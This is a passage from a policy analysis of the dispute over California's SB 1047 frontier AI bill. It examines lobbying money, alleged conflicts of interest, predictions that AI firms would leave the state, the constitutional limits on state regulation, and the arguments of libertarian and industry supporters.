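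Companies can also capture a regulator after a law passes, by influencing the officials who write the rules. The bill's enrolled text addressed this by barring members of the Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. The seat reserved for the AI industry would therefore have had to go to someone without a stake in a covered developer. But the ban would have ended with the member's term, so a member could have approved lenient rules and then taken a job with a company that benefited from them.

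### What the companies spent

California requires companies to report what they spend lobbying the state, but the reports do not break down the spending by bill. The figures below come from CalMatters, including its article *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

| Company | Period | Reported spending on state lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | July to September 2024 | $10.7 million |
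| Amazon | July to September 2024 | More than $918,000 |
| Meta | July to September 2024 | Nearly $366,000 |
| OpenAI | All of 2024, its first year of lobbying the state | Nearly $140,000 |
| Anthropic | All of 2025, the first year it reported any | More than $200,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | All of 2025, a record for the firm | $300,000 |

Most of Google's total, $9.75 million, went to two groups that advertised against bills to make technology platforms pay for news. That left about $950,000 for more than 30 bills, including SB 1047. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's work against his bill inside the Capitol was "not a tidal wave" and that the company was more active online.

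Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September. The legislature had already voted, and Newsom, who still had to decide on the bill, did not receive any of the money.

Lobbying reports omit much of what companies do to influence a bill, such as publishing articles or organizing start-ups to sign letters. The reported sums were small by later standards. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying in California in 2025 and put another $20 million into a committee to elect candidates who favour fewer AI rules.

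### The Center for AI Safety and its donors

From the New World's other accusation concerned the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. The newsletter called the center "SBF-funded", meaning it had taken money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury had convicted of fraud. It also named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as a donor to the wider movement. In August, the newsletter wrote that the bill served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors".

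The best-documented money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Moskovitz funds. It had given the center about $10 million, according to Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about human extinction. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things".

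FTX collapsed in November 2022, fifteen months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so Bankman-Fried could not have been paying for the campaign in 2024. From the New World did not explain how the other donors would profit from the bill. It objected that they believed AI might destroy humanity and paid people to act on that belief. Most advocacy, including that of free-market think tanks, relies on donors who share its views.

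Pirate Wires claimed that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". In its account, Wiener contacted the center about AI regulation, the center set up the lobbying arm, and Wiener then asked that arm to co-sponsor a bill. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the lobbying arm, said that it gave technical advice but that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". According to Astral Codex Ten, another sponsor, Economic Security California Action's parent network, contributed the idea of a public computing cluster.

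The advocates clearly shaped the original bill, and outside sponsors commonly help draft bills in California. The advocates had less control over the later amendments. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee proposed removing the limited duty exemption, and Anthropic asked for several of the changes that legislators made in August.

Ball questioned the motives of some of the bill's supporters. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill, and Ball wrote that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk and would back anything that "hurts AI". The union's letter to Newsom, as Astral Codex Ten described it, was mainly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. Hardly anything in SB 1047 would have helped with either, so the actors' support was weak evidence that the bill would prevent catastrophes.

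Similar accusations continued after the bill failed. In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon suggested that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

### Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

The most specific allegation came from Pirate Wires, which in effect accused Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, of both wanting the law on moral grounds and standing to profit from it. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for making AI systems safer and more secure. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people with these two motives.

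The dispute took about three weeks:

- **2 July 2024:** Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 before a legislative committee. Gray Swan had not yet launched publicly.
- **16 July:** Gray Swan launched, with two products called Shade and Cygnet.
- **17 July:** Hendrycks answered critics online, writing that Gray Swan had no intention of offering the audits that the bill required.
- **19 July:** Pirate Wires published its article.
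- **25 July:** Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake.

In that announcement, Gray Swan (2024) said Hendrycks wanted to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company took no position on the bill and did not disclose how much of the company Hendrycks had owned. Astral Codex Ten later valued the stake at about $20 million, but its account relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, and shares in a newly launched private company have no firm price.

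Hendrycks had a conflict of interest while he was promoting the bill, and the public had little chance of knowing about it when he testified. Giving up the shares ended the conflict involving Gray Swan. It is also some evidence that he was not supporting SB 1047 for the money, since someone with that motive would have had good reason to keep the stake and stop campaigning.

### Whether the audits would have created business for Gray Swan

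Pirate Wires first reported that the Frontier Model Division could choose the auditors, but later corrected the claim. The bill's text that July would not have required audits for more than three years. Legislators moved the requirement up to 2026 only after Hendrycks had announced that he would divest.

Hendrycks argued that the audits would resemble those of the accounting firm PwC, in that the auditor would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good enough. The enrolled text partly supports him. It required auditors to report on the developer's compliance, its internal controls and the managers responsible for them, which is familiar work for an accounting firm. But the duties they had to check included taking reasonable care, which is hard to judge in testing without some view on the quality of the tests.

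Pirate Wires had a better argument that Gray Swan could have gained business indirectly. Even if Gray Swan never audited anyone, the bill's testing duties would have given developers a reason to buy a tool such as Shade to produce the test results that auditors wanted to see.

That market would have been small, because five large companies with their own safety teams would have developed most of the ten or so covered models estimated earlier. If all five had paid Gray Swan $1 million a year, the $5 million would have mattered to a young company. But Gray Swan was also selling to developers far below the threshold, and it had already won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government.

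Pirate Wires also feared that Gray Swan would set the standards for the industry. Under the enrolled text, the Government Operations Agency would have written the audit rules, which had to protect auditors' independence. A firm that sold testing tools to a developer would probably have had trouble qualifying as that developer's auditor.

California never created a market for compulsory AI audits. In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that SB 53 require audits, but wanted to delay them so that a "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. The version Newsom signed had no audit requirement, according to Mission Local.

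### Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li

Supporters made similar accusations against Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose financial interest as an investor in AI start-ups was public. Lovely and Shakeel Hashim reported that the firm also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. After the veto, Martin Casado, the a16z partner who had argued most forcefully against the bill, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*).

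Li's connection to the firm was less obvious to readers. In August 2024, she argued in *Fortune* that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI. Lovely and Hashim pointed out that the article did not mention a16z's investment in her start-up, World Labs. Goldman (2024) had already reported the investment in *Fortune* on 6 May, citing a Reuters report that also named Radical Ventures, an investment firm where Li was a scientific partner. World Labs later raised $230 million in a round that a16z co-led, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. Casado was an early investor in World Labs, according to *Fei-Fei Li*, a16z's page for a podcast with Li, Casado and Torenberg (2025).

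These facts show a financial link between Li and a16z, but they do not show that a16z asked her to write the article or influenced its content. World Labs was unlikely to face the bill's duties soon. At the prices used earlier, a single training run large enough to be covered would have cost about $139 million, or 60 per cent of what the company raised in that round. Li's interest lay more in the health of the start-up economy and in good relations with her investors.

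The omission mattered more once politicians began to cite Li. Nancy Pelosi and a group of California's members of Congress both cited Li's article when they opposed the bill, and Pelosi called her one of the top AI thinkers in the world. Neither mentioned the investment. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members of Congress in its own letter. A reader might have taken these statements for independent judgements, although they partly depended on the same article.

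Supporters of the bill also suspected that Newsom's donors had influenced his veto. Astral Codex Ten singled out Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The blog inferred that Newsom owed Conway a favour, but offered no evidence that the donation affected the veto.

### How much an interest should count

A conflict of interest can make someone's opposition to a bill weaker evidence that the bill is harmful. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". If he was right and, for example, an investment firm would oppose 95 per cent of harmful AI bills and 90 per cent of harmless ones, its opposition would multiply the odds that a bill is harmful by only about 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90). Opposition from an independent expert who would oppose 80 per cent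 of harmful bills and 20 per cent of harmless ones would multiply the odds by four.

Li should have disclosed the investment, because readers who took her for an independent expert may have given her opinion more weight than it deserved. The same reasoning applies to the Center for AI Safety, since a group that fears human extinction would probably support most bills that promised to reduce the risk.

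But a low ratio only makes the opinion weak evidence. It does not make the opposite view more likely, and it matters little when someone gives an argument that others can check. Anyone could compare Li's claim about the shutdown requirement with the bill's definition of a full shutdown, whose meaning did not depend on who had invested in her company.

A claimant's motives matter most when outsiders cannot check the claim. The venture capital firm a16z, which wanted the bill to fail, wrote that training costs at early-stage start-ups "routinely exceed" $100 million, relying partly on its knowledge of companies it had invested in. Readers had good reason to ask for figures, and the training costs that Denain and Wu later estimated are a better reason to doubt the claim than a16z's investments are.

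## The prediction that AI companies and investment would leave California

Investors, trade associations and OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California. More than 140 founders signed Y Combinator's June letter, which warned that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent" (Gardiner and Korte, 2024, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, Politico). The letter argued that companies elsewhere would escape the bill's legal burden, "thus creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California".

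a16z predicted a chilling effect on "AI investment and expansion" in an open letter that Fortune quoted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, in its veto request (CCIA, 2024), expected investment to move to technology hubs elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The Chamber of Progress wrote that companies would flee and take "their tax revenue with them", and called the perjury clause a surefire way to make developers leave. Legislators removed that clause in August, but later that month OpenAI still predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state".

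A free-market coalition made a more modest claim in a letter that R Street Institute published. It argued that even a marginal shift of start-ups away from California could hurt the state, which had a budget deficit and relied heavily on taxing capital gains. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) repeated the argument on 6 August. The argument is plausible because a single successful start-up can produce large taxable gains for its founders and investors, so the state could lose a lot of revenue without an exodus. But the association was describing an old version of the bill, since it still objected to the safety determination that legislators had removed by June.

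### Evidence from before the bill

a16z offered most of the evidence in its August letter to Wiener. It named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in other states. Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved to Texas, while Apple had announced a campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina but kept its headquarters in California. The headline that a16z cited for Hewlett Packard Enterprise gave its reasons as saving costs and recruiting talent. Elon Musk, who announced Tesla's move in 2021, supported SB 1047 three years later. Companies clearly do leave California, but these examples are poor evidence that safety rules make them go.

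The firm also cited figures from CompTIA, a technology trade association, showing that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. These figures cover the whole technology sector, which was laying off workers after a hiring boom during the pandemic.

Figures for AI alone looked much healthier. NVCA reported that California's AI start-ups had raised $31 billion so far in 2024 and $159 billion since 2020. More than 4,200 companies shared the larger sum, an average of about $38 million each. That is well under half the computing cost of the smallest model the bill covered, and most of these companies would have had no duties under the bill to avoid by leaving California.

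As evidence that developers might withhold products, a16z cited announcements by Apple and Meta that they would not offer some AI models in the European Union. Zoe Lofgren also cited Meta in her August letter from the House Science Committee Democrats. However, according to the article a16z cited, Apple made its decision because of the EU's "big tech law", the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large platforms. Meta's decision is a closer comparison because it concerned an advanced AI model. But Meta could skip a European release without relocating any staff, whereas OpenAI would have had to withhold its products from its home state.

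Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, drew the opposite lesson from Europe. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* called fears of a mass exodus "contrived" and said that OpenAI had said the same about the EU's AI Act, "but it didn't happen". A year later, OpenAI (2025) announced that it intended to sign the act's code of practice. OpenAI's record is a reason to discount what a company says about leaving while a bill is pending.

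### Whether the bill would have followed a company out of the state

Y Combinator's argument depended on companies being able to escape the bill by moving. Wiener replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, as the state's data privacy laws did. Gandhi repeated this for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI raised the prospect of companies leaving, Wiener called it a "tired argument".

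a16z replied that the bill did not require a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or have any other connection to the state.

The firm was right about the wording. The California Legislature's enrolled text defines a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", including by fine-tuning on a large enough scale. A "person" can be an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental group. Neither definition mentions California, and neither does the rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The definition of critical infrastructure refers to harm "in the state", but that phrase limits which cyberattacks count, not which developers the bill covers. The text does not contain Wiener's phrase "doing business in California".

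SB 1047 named no place, so read literally it would have covered a developer in Texas or Tokyo with no Californian customers. Courts usually avoid such a reading by applying the presumption against extraterritoriality, the assumption that a state legislature intends to regulate only conduct inside its borders unless it indicates otherwise. For example, a16z cited a 2020 decision in which a Californian court refused to apply the state's labour law to a non-resident employee's work in other states, even though the employee sometimes worked in California.

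The presumption depends on where the regulated conduct takes place, so the location of a company's headquarters would not have determined whether SB 1047 applied. If a company had trained a model in Texas and sold access to it in California, a court could have held that the duties before training did not apply, because the training happened outside the state. The court could still have enforced the duties to test the model and add safeguards before release, because the company made the model available in California.

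Allon Kedem, an appellate lawyer, described a similar approach in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, saying that courts may read a broadly worded state law as covering only products sold, used or deployed in the state, partly to avoid a constitutional conflict. The Attorney General could have argued for a wider reading of SB 1047, because its final provisions required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

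### The constitutional limit on state laws

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred that this also limits what states can do, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call the limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Paul Mezzina, another lawyer on the a16z programme, divided it into three rules:

- A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states.
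- A state may not directly regulate conduct in other states, though courts disagree about how much of this rule survives.
- A state may not burden interstate commerce if the burden is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Lawyers call this test *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 case.

A claim of discrimination would have been weak, because SB 1047 did not favour Californian developers. The rule about conduct in other states was a bigger problem.

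In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in conditions the state considered inhumane. The law regulated sales in California, although farmers elsewhere had to change their practices to sell there. Mezzina contrasted this with a hypothetical law against raising pigs inhumanely in another state if the pork later reached California. He thought such a law would still raise serious constitutional questions.

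SB 1047's release rules resembled the ban on selling pork, at least for models offered to Californians, but its requirements before training were closer to telling an Iowa farmer how to raise pigs. The outcome of a lawsuit would have been hard to predict. The American Innovators Network (2025), a start-up advocacy group, acknowledged that a law's practical effects in other states are not enough to invalidate it, but thought it unclear what regulation across state borders is still allowed. *Bounded Extraterritoriality*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, likewise describes the doctrine as unclear in theory and practice.

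a16z also argued that the bill would fail *Pike* balancing because its burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". Mezzina said that judges usually look for extreme cases. He gave the example of an Iowa law against 65-foot trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest. Trucks had to avoid Iowa or move their cargo into smaller trailers, and the court did not believe that the rule made the roads safer. Whether SB 1047 was a similar case would have depended largely on whether the judge believed that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

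An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, argues that such challenges to state AI laws are generally weak. Online companies can now identify where their users are and adjust their products for each state, so they can comply with one state's law without changing the product everywhere. This is a good answer to complaints about release rules, but it is less convincing for training rules, since a company can switch off a feature for Californians much more easily than it can train a separate model for them.

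Legislators could have avoided part of the dispute by stating that SB 1047 applied to companies "doing business in California". One of the state's climate disclosure laws uses that phrase and covers companies whether or not they are based there. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed claims that the climate law unlawfully regulated conduct outside the state, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. The phrase would have given Wiener's assurance a basis in the text of SB 1047, although the bill's rules about training might still have faced a constitutional challenge.

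a16z's legal arguments also conflicted with its economic forecast. Leaving California would not have helped companies if the bill still applied to them elsewhere, and if leaving did let them avoid it, the bill would have burdened developers in other states less. A lawyer can reasonably make both arguments in case a judge rejects one, but they cannot both be true of the same company. The firm later emphasised the burden on outsiders, complaining in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI bills raise costs even for small developers "with no ties to those states".

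### When leaving would have paid

A company's reason to move would have depended on how courts interpreted the bill.

| Who or what the bill covers | Company moves but still sells in California | Company moves and stops selling in California |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a large enough model | Still covered | Still covered, unless a court finds this unconstitutional |
| Developers doing business in California | Still covered | Not covered |
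| Training and release within California | Free of the duties before training, but not those before release | Not covered |
| Only developers based in California | Not covered | Not covered |

Y Combinator's warning relied on the last of these readings, which the bill's text does not support. Wiener assumed that doing business in California was enough for the bill to apply to a company. Given the presumption against extraterritoriality, the most likely result is that the bill would have applied differently to training and release.

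Under that reading, a company could have rented computers in Nevada and left its staff in San Francisco. California would have lost some data-centre business but few of the high-paid jobs and taxable gains that opponents wanted to protect. However, the bill did not settle where training takes place. If courts had decided that it takes place where the engineers direct it, the company would have had to move its engineers as well, and California would have lost more.

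One provision could have created the incentive to leave California that Y Combinator feared. If a court held that applying the bill to some developers was invalid, the bill would still have applied to the others. A court could therefore have exempted out-of-state developers on constitutional grounds while Californian ones remained subject to the bill. This possibility was a better argument for the prediction than the old headquarters moves.

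Giving up Californian customers would rarely have made sense. A developer earning $2 billion a year, 5 per cent of it in California, would have lost $100 million in annual revenue to avoid perhaps $5 million in compliance costs, the figure used earlier. Fear of a large lawsuit might have changed that calculation, but only if the company considered the risk very high. Experienced researchers would also have been harder to hire outside Silicon Valley. AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies at Berkeley whom Gandhi quoted, expected the region to keep its advantage under a law with "a small burden of compliance".

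Wiener's answer should not reassure libertarians, because a law that applies to companies wherever they move weakens competition between states. That competition discourages legislators from passing costly rules. Such a law also lets California set rules for people who cannot vote there. Kevin Frazier later made a broader constitutional case for national rules at the Cato Institute. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the Constitution's drafters considered some questions too consequential for individual states to resolve.

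### What happened around SB 53

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is the nearest available test of the prediction. That day, the governor's office reported in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that California was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and had 15.7 per cent of American AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8 per cent in Texas. More than half of global venture funding for AI and machine-learning start-ups that year had gone to the Bay Area.

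The Chamber of Progress (2024) had put the number of top companies at 35 in April 2024. The apparent loss of three does not show that any company moved, because the two counts may come from different rankings. Both counts were also made before SB 53 could have had any effect.

The 2024 funding figure is some evidence of how investors reacted to SB 1047, which was before the legislature or the governor for almost eight months of that year. Investors kept putting money into Californian AI companies throughout the dispute, so the prospect of the bill did not cause a visible flight of capital. Some may have expected a veto, so this does not prove that they would have done the same if the bill had become law.

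The funding shares for 2025 and 2026 would be a more direct test, but the Bay Area's share could fall without any company leaving. If investors put $100 billion into AI start-ups, $55 billion of it in the Bay Area, an additional $10 billion investment in a Texas company would cut the Bay Area's share from 55 to 50 per cent. Evidence that a company had moved its researchers out of California and blamed SB 53 would be more informative, especially if the company gave investors the same reason.

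Companies could also lobby or sue over state rules instead of leaving. In August 2025, while legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI asked California to lead in aligning state rules with international standards. In April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). President Trump had ordered the department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. A company that expected the federal government to defeat SB 53 had less reason to pay to leave California.

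SB 53 is an imperfect substitute for SB 1047 because it mainly requires disclosure and is cheaper to comply with. Companies that stayed under SB 53 might still have left under the stricter bill. Departures because of SB 53 would therefore be strong evidence for the critics, but a lack of departures would be only weak evidence against them. The two are more alike in geographical reach, since neither contains a provision limiting it to development or deployment in California.

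Moving out of California has also become less useful as other states have adopted similar laws. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Senator Scott Wiener's office lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with the strongest frontier AI safety laws. A developer could still move to a state without such a law, but it would have to consider whether the laws of those three states applied to its sales in them.

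### The claim that China would take the lead

Opponents extended the argument from California to the whole country. a16z warned that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and said this was "the worst time" to burden American developers. It listed China among the places where California's developers might go, but named no American company considering such a move.

A more plausible danger was that the bill would slow American companies at home. If American models were four months ahead of Chinese ones and the bill delayed each release by one month, their lead in the market would shrink by a quarter. Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so even a short delay could matter.

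The length of any delay would have depended on how much extra work the bill created. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that leading developers had already promised governments most of what SB 1047 required. A company that kept those promises would have needed extra time mainly for audits and paperwork. It would have lost customers and revenue if it released a model late, but its researchers could have kept working on the next one, because the final bill's ban on risky models did not cover training.

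The bill's requirement that companies guard models against state hackers might have helped the United States stay ahead in AI, because a competitor that steals a model's weights immediately gains the benefit of an expensive training run. How much it would have helped depends on whether companies would have taken the same precautions anyway.

As with open-weight models, China's progress since 2024 can neither confirm nor refute the prediction, because the bill never took effect.

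OpenAI wanted a federal framework, rather than state laws, to help the United States keep its advantage over China. But a federal testing requirement that delayed releases by a month would slow American companies as much as a state requirement with the same delay. The case for federal rules therefore depends on their being better designed or sparing companies from conflicting state laws, and OpenAI did not identify a conflict between SB 1047 and any other state's law in its letter.

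## Supporters from libertarian and technology circles

Elon Musk, who had moved Tesla's headquarters out of California, wrote on 26 August 2024 that the state "should probably pass" SB 1047. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people (Fortune, 2024). He explained that he had wanted AI regulation for over 20 years, "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk". Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) quotes him saying that he was only being consistent.

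Musk argued that governments should regulate AI as they do other products, which is not a libertarian position. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought Musk's support weakened the opponents' story of "nanny-state Democrats trying to crush progress", because few people could call Musk either of those things. Adam Thierer accused Musk of hypocrisy for warning that AI threatened humanity while hiring AI engineers.

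Alexander partly credited Musk's statement to Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety. Alexander also corrected his earlier figure of $20 million for the shares Hendrycks had given up. That was the value of the xAI equity Hendrycks said he had turned down, and the Gray Swan stake was worth far less.

### Who was a libertarian

Aidan McLau, the founder of the start-up Topology AI, described himself as an "accelerationist, libertarian, and ai founder" when he announced his support for the bill. He argued that governments require seat belts and driving licences partly so that nobody feels the need to ban cars. He promised to be among the first to object if California went much further.

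Zvi Mowshowitz also leaned libertarian. He wrote that the online argument had always been "between libertarians and more extreme libertarians", all of whom hated regulation. This was true of many of the people he argued with, but the coalition supporting the bill also included a progressive non-profit and members of an actors' union.

Alexander did not call himself a libertarian in his posts on the bill, but he shared some libertarian instincts. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2024, he joked that if California's senate declared the sky blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green. He came to support the bill after reading Mowshowitz's analysis.

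Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI, was further from libertarianism. His *In Support of SB 1047* called the dispute a kind of battle familiar to "any Democrat", with most of the public on one side and financial interests on the other. He described "hardcore libertarians" as people who would reject government intervention even if the fate of the planet depended on it.

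Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, praised the bill's amendments but did not endorse it. He had worried that a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover more models as computing became cheaper, and that the shutdown rule might in effect ban open source. In comments quoted in *AI #78*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, he said later versions had resolved both concerns. After Musk's post, he still asked what evidence there was that the bill would restrict open weights, according to Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate*.

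### Employees and Anthropic

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employees who dismissed talk of an exodus from California, had left the company partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, which several of those companies opposed.

In July, Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators adopted its amendments. They adopted many of them, and on 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the letter was not an endorsement.

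Amodei saw three main benefits in the bill: it would require companies to write safety plans and be honest with the public about them, deter harm through a clearer standard of care, and encourage research into reducing the risks. He still disliked the rules on injunctions and audits, and the requirement for cloud companies to check their customers. He thought serious misuse of AI might become possible in as little as one to three years.

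Anthropic's letter was good evidence that a leading developer could comply with the bill, because Anthropic would have had to comply itself. It was weaker evidence about the cost to other companies, since Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy.

### Reading the bill clause by clause

Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole bill, quoted each important provision, and restated it in plain English. He then went through the objections one by one, marking some as false and others as moot because legislators had changed the text.

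In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he compared the June changes with the earlier text closely enough to notice that legislators had added the word "nonderivative" to one clause. He also explained a new duty to tell customers how much computing was used to train a model, so that they could "divide by four" to find the point at which a fine-tuned model became their own responsibility.

This work exposed many claims about provisions that were not in the bill. Lowering the $100 million threshold would have required a new law, but someone told Mowshowitz of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that officials could not lower it.

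Mowshowitz made a smaller mistake about the threshold for operations. He wrote that lowering it would have no effect, because he expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by 2027. At the prices used earlier, they would cost more, so the state agency could have extended the bill to slightly smaller models by lowering it.

He granted that the bill had several faults:

- The rules for cloud companies could have been a separate bill, and the fines for breaking them were low enough that a company might choose to pay.
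- The thresholds were partly guesses.
- Some of the work for audits would go into proving compliance rather than improving safety. He cited a lightly traded prediction market that gave an 81 per cent chance of an audit being available for under $500,000.
- A federal law would have been better, though he did not expect Congress to pass one soon.

Alexander had found other problems in May. He thought legislators should clarify the rule against starting to train a model that might prove unsafe, and that the original developer should not be responsible for someone who spent tens of millions of dollars making its model more intelligent. Later amendments dealt with both.

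Alexander acknowledged that reading a law closely cannot settle how judges will apply it years later. He had just reviewed a book by Richard Hanania, who argued that courts had gradually stretched the Civil Rights Act beyond its original intent. Alexander wrote that the same bill "could be excellent or terrible", depending on who interpreted it.

### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

Most libertarians accept that the law may stop people from endangering others without their consent. Aaronson applied this principle to open-weight models in a reply to his readers. He imagined a company whose tests show that its model could help almost anyone engineer a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone else removes the refusals with a day of computing and publishes the modified model, which a third person uses to kill ten million people.

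Aaronson thought that only the third person had murderous intent, but that the other two were guilty of something like reckless endangerment. He wrote that if the threat of liability stopped the company from publishing the weights, that was "the intended effect" of the law.

His example is persuasive because the company knows about the danger. One of his readers, Nick Moran, described a harder case. An attacker connects a harmless coding model to a search program that tries many variations of the model's code until one works as a cyberweapon. The bill required developers to consider such combinations, even though the other software might not exist yet, and it set no limit on how much the attacker might spend. The final text excluded harm that the model had not materially contributed to and required only reasonable care, but a developer would still have had trouble knowing how many combinations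 to test.

Free-market critics replied that legislators should wait for harms they could identify. Rinehart wrote that technology rules impose serious costs, so policymakers should match them to "clearly established harms". Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* objected that developers would be liable for modifications and misuse by bad actors.

In The Cognitive Revolution's August 2024 podcast *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, Dean Ball said that investigators rarely know all the software used in a cyberattack and would be even less likely to have the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. They might learn that a model had played a part but not how much it helped. Ball feared that an ambitious prosecutor would sue anyway and that one judge's poor ruling would set a national standard. But missing evidence would also have made the state's case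 harder, since the state had to prove that the developer was at fault.

### Liability and disclosure instead of licences

Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, argued on the same podcast that people could support SB 1047 without believing any particular forecast about AI. A licensing system imposes large costs even if every model turns out to be harmless, whereas under a liability regime a developer pays heavily only if something goes wrong, and it can choose its own tests. Aaronson wrote that anyone who thought it ridiculous to expect serious harm from current models should have no objection to such a regime.

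Mowshowitz thought critics who wanted a more precise standard than reasonable care had not considered the alternatives. If a company wants the government to tell it beforehand that its model is acceptable, the government has to evaluate the model before release, which a libertarian should like less than a vague standard.

However, the bill also imposed duties before any harm occurred. Neil, a reader of Aaronson's blog, expected every company to file much the same safety plan, because the best defence in court would be that everyone else had done the same. If the shared plan had a flaw, all the companies would fail in the same way. Ball similarly feared that officials would issue memos full of flowcharts, and that companies would tick the boxes while missing a danger nobody had listed.

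The final text gave some support to Neil's prediction, since it required courts to compare a developer's plan with those of its competitors. But a developer with a better plan than its rivals would have had a stronger defence, and publishing the plans would have given outsiders a chance to find any flaw the plans shared.

Ball also objected to the disclosure requirements. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that the annual assessment would in effect make open-weight developers declare their models less secure than closed ones, and that people would use the declaration against them. He was probably right about how opponents would use it, but a supporter of disclosure would think the public should know about a real difference in security.

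### A rule for a few large companies

The bill's narrow coverage also appealed to people who disliked regulation. McLau argued that a company with $100 million to train a model could afford some auditing. Alexander estimated in May that safety testing would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of training a next-generation model.

Ball agreed that the August version was much better than the original, but he did not think it was a small step just because it would regulate few companies. On the podcast, he compared it to being "a little bit pregnant". In his view, even a light exception to permissionless innovation was a radical change that made further exceptions easier.

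Aaronson answered this kind of objection. He wrote that the opponents' case made sense to him only as a claim that the bill's contents did not matter, because people worried about catastrophe would kill the industry once they had any say. He pointed out that the same argument would rule out every AI regulation. This is a good reply to someone who claims to object only to SB 1047's details, but it does not refute Ball, who accepted that some model-level regulation would eventually be necessary and wanted more evidence before legislators took the first step.

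Ball also worried that state and federal regulators could make conflicting demands. He said that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had hinted that the agency might act against companies that built a following with open models and then closed them. If Meta found its next model too dangerous to publish, it might have had to risk action from California for releasing it or from the FTC for withholding it.

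### The prospect of a harsher law

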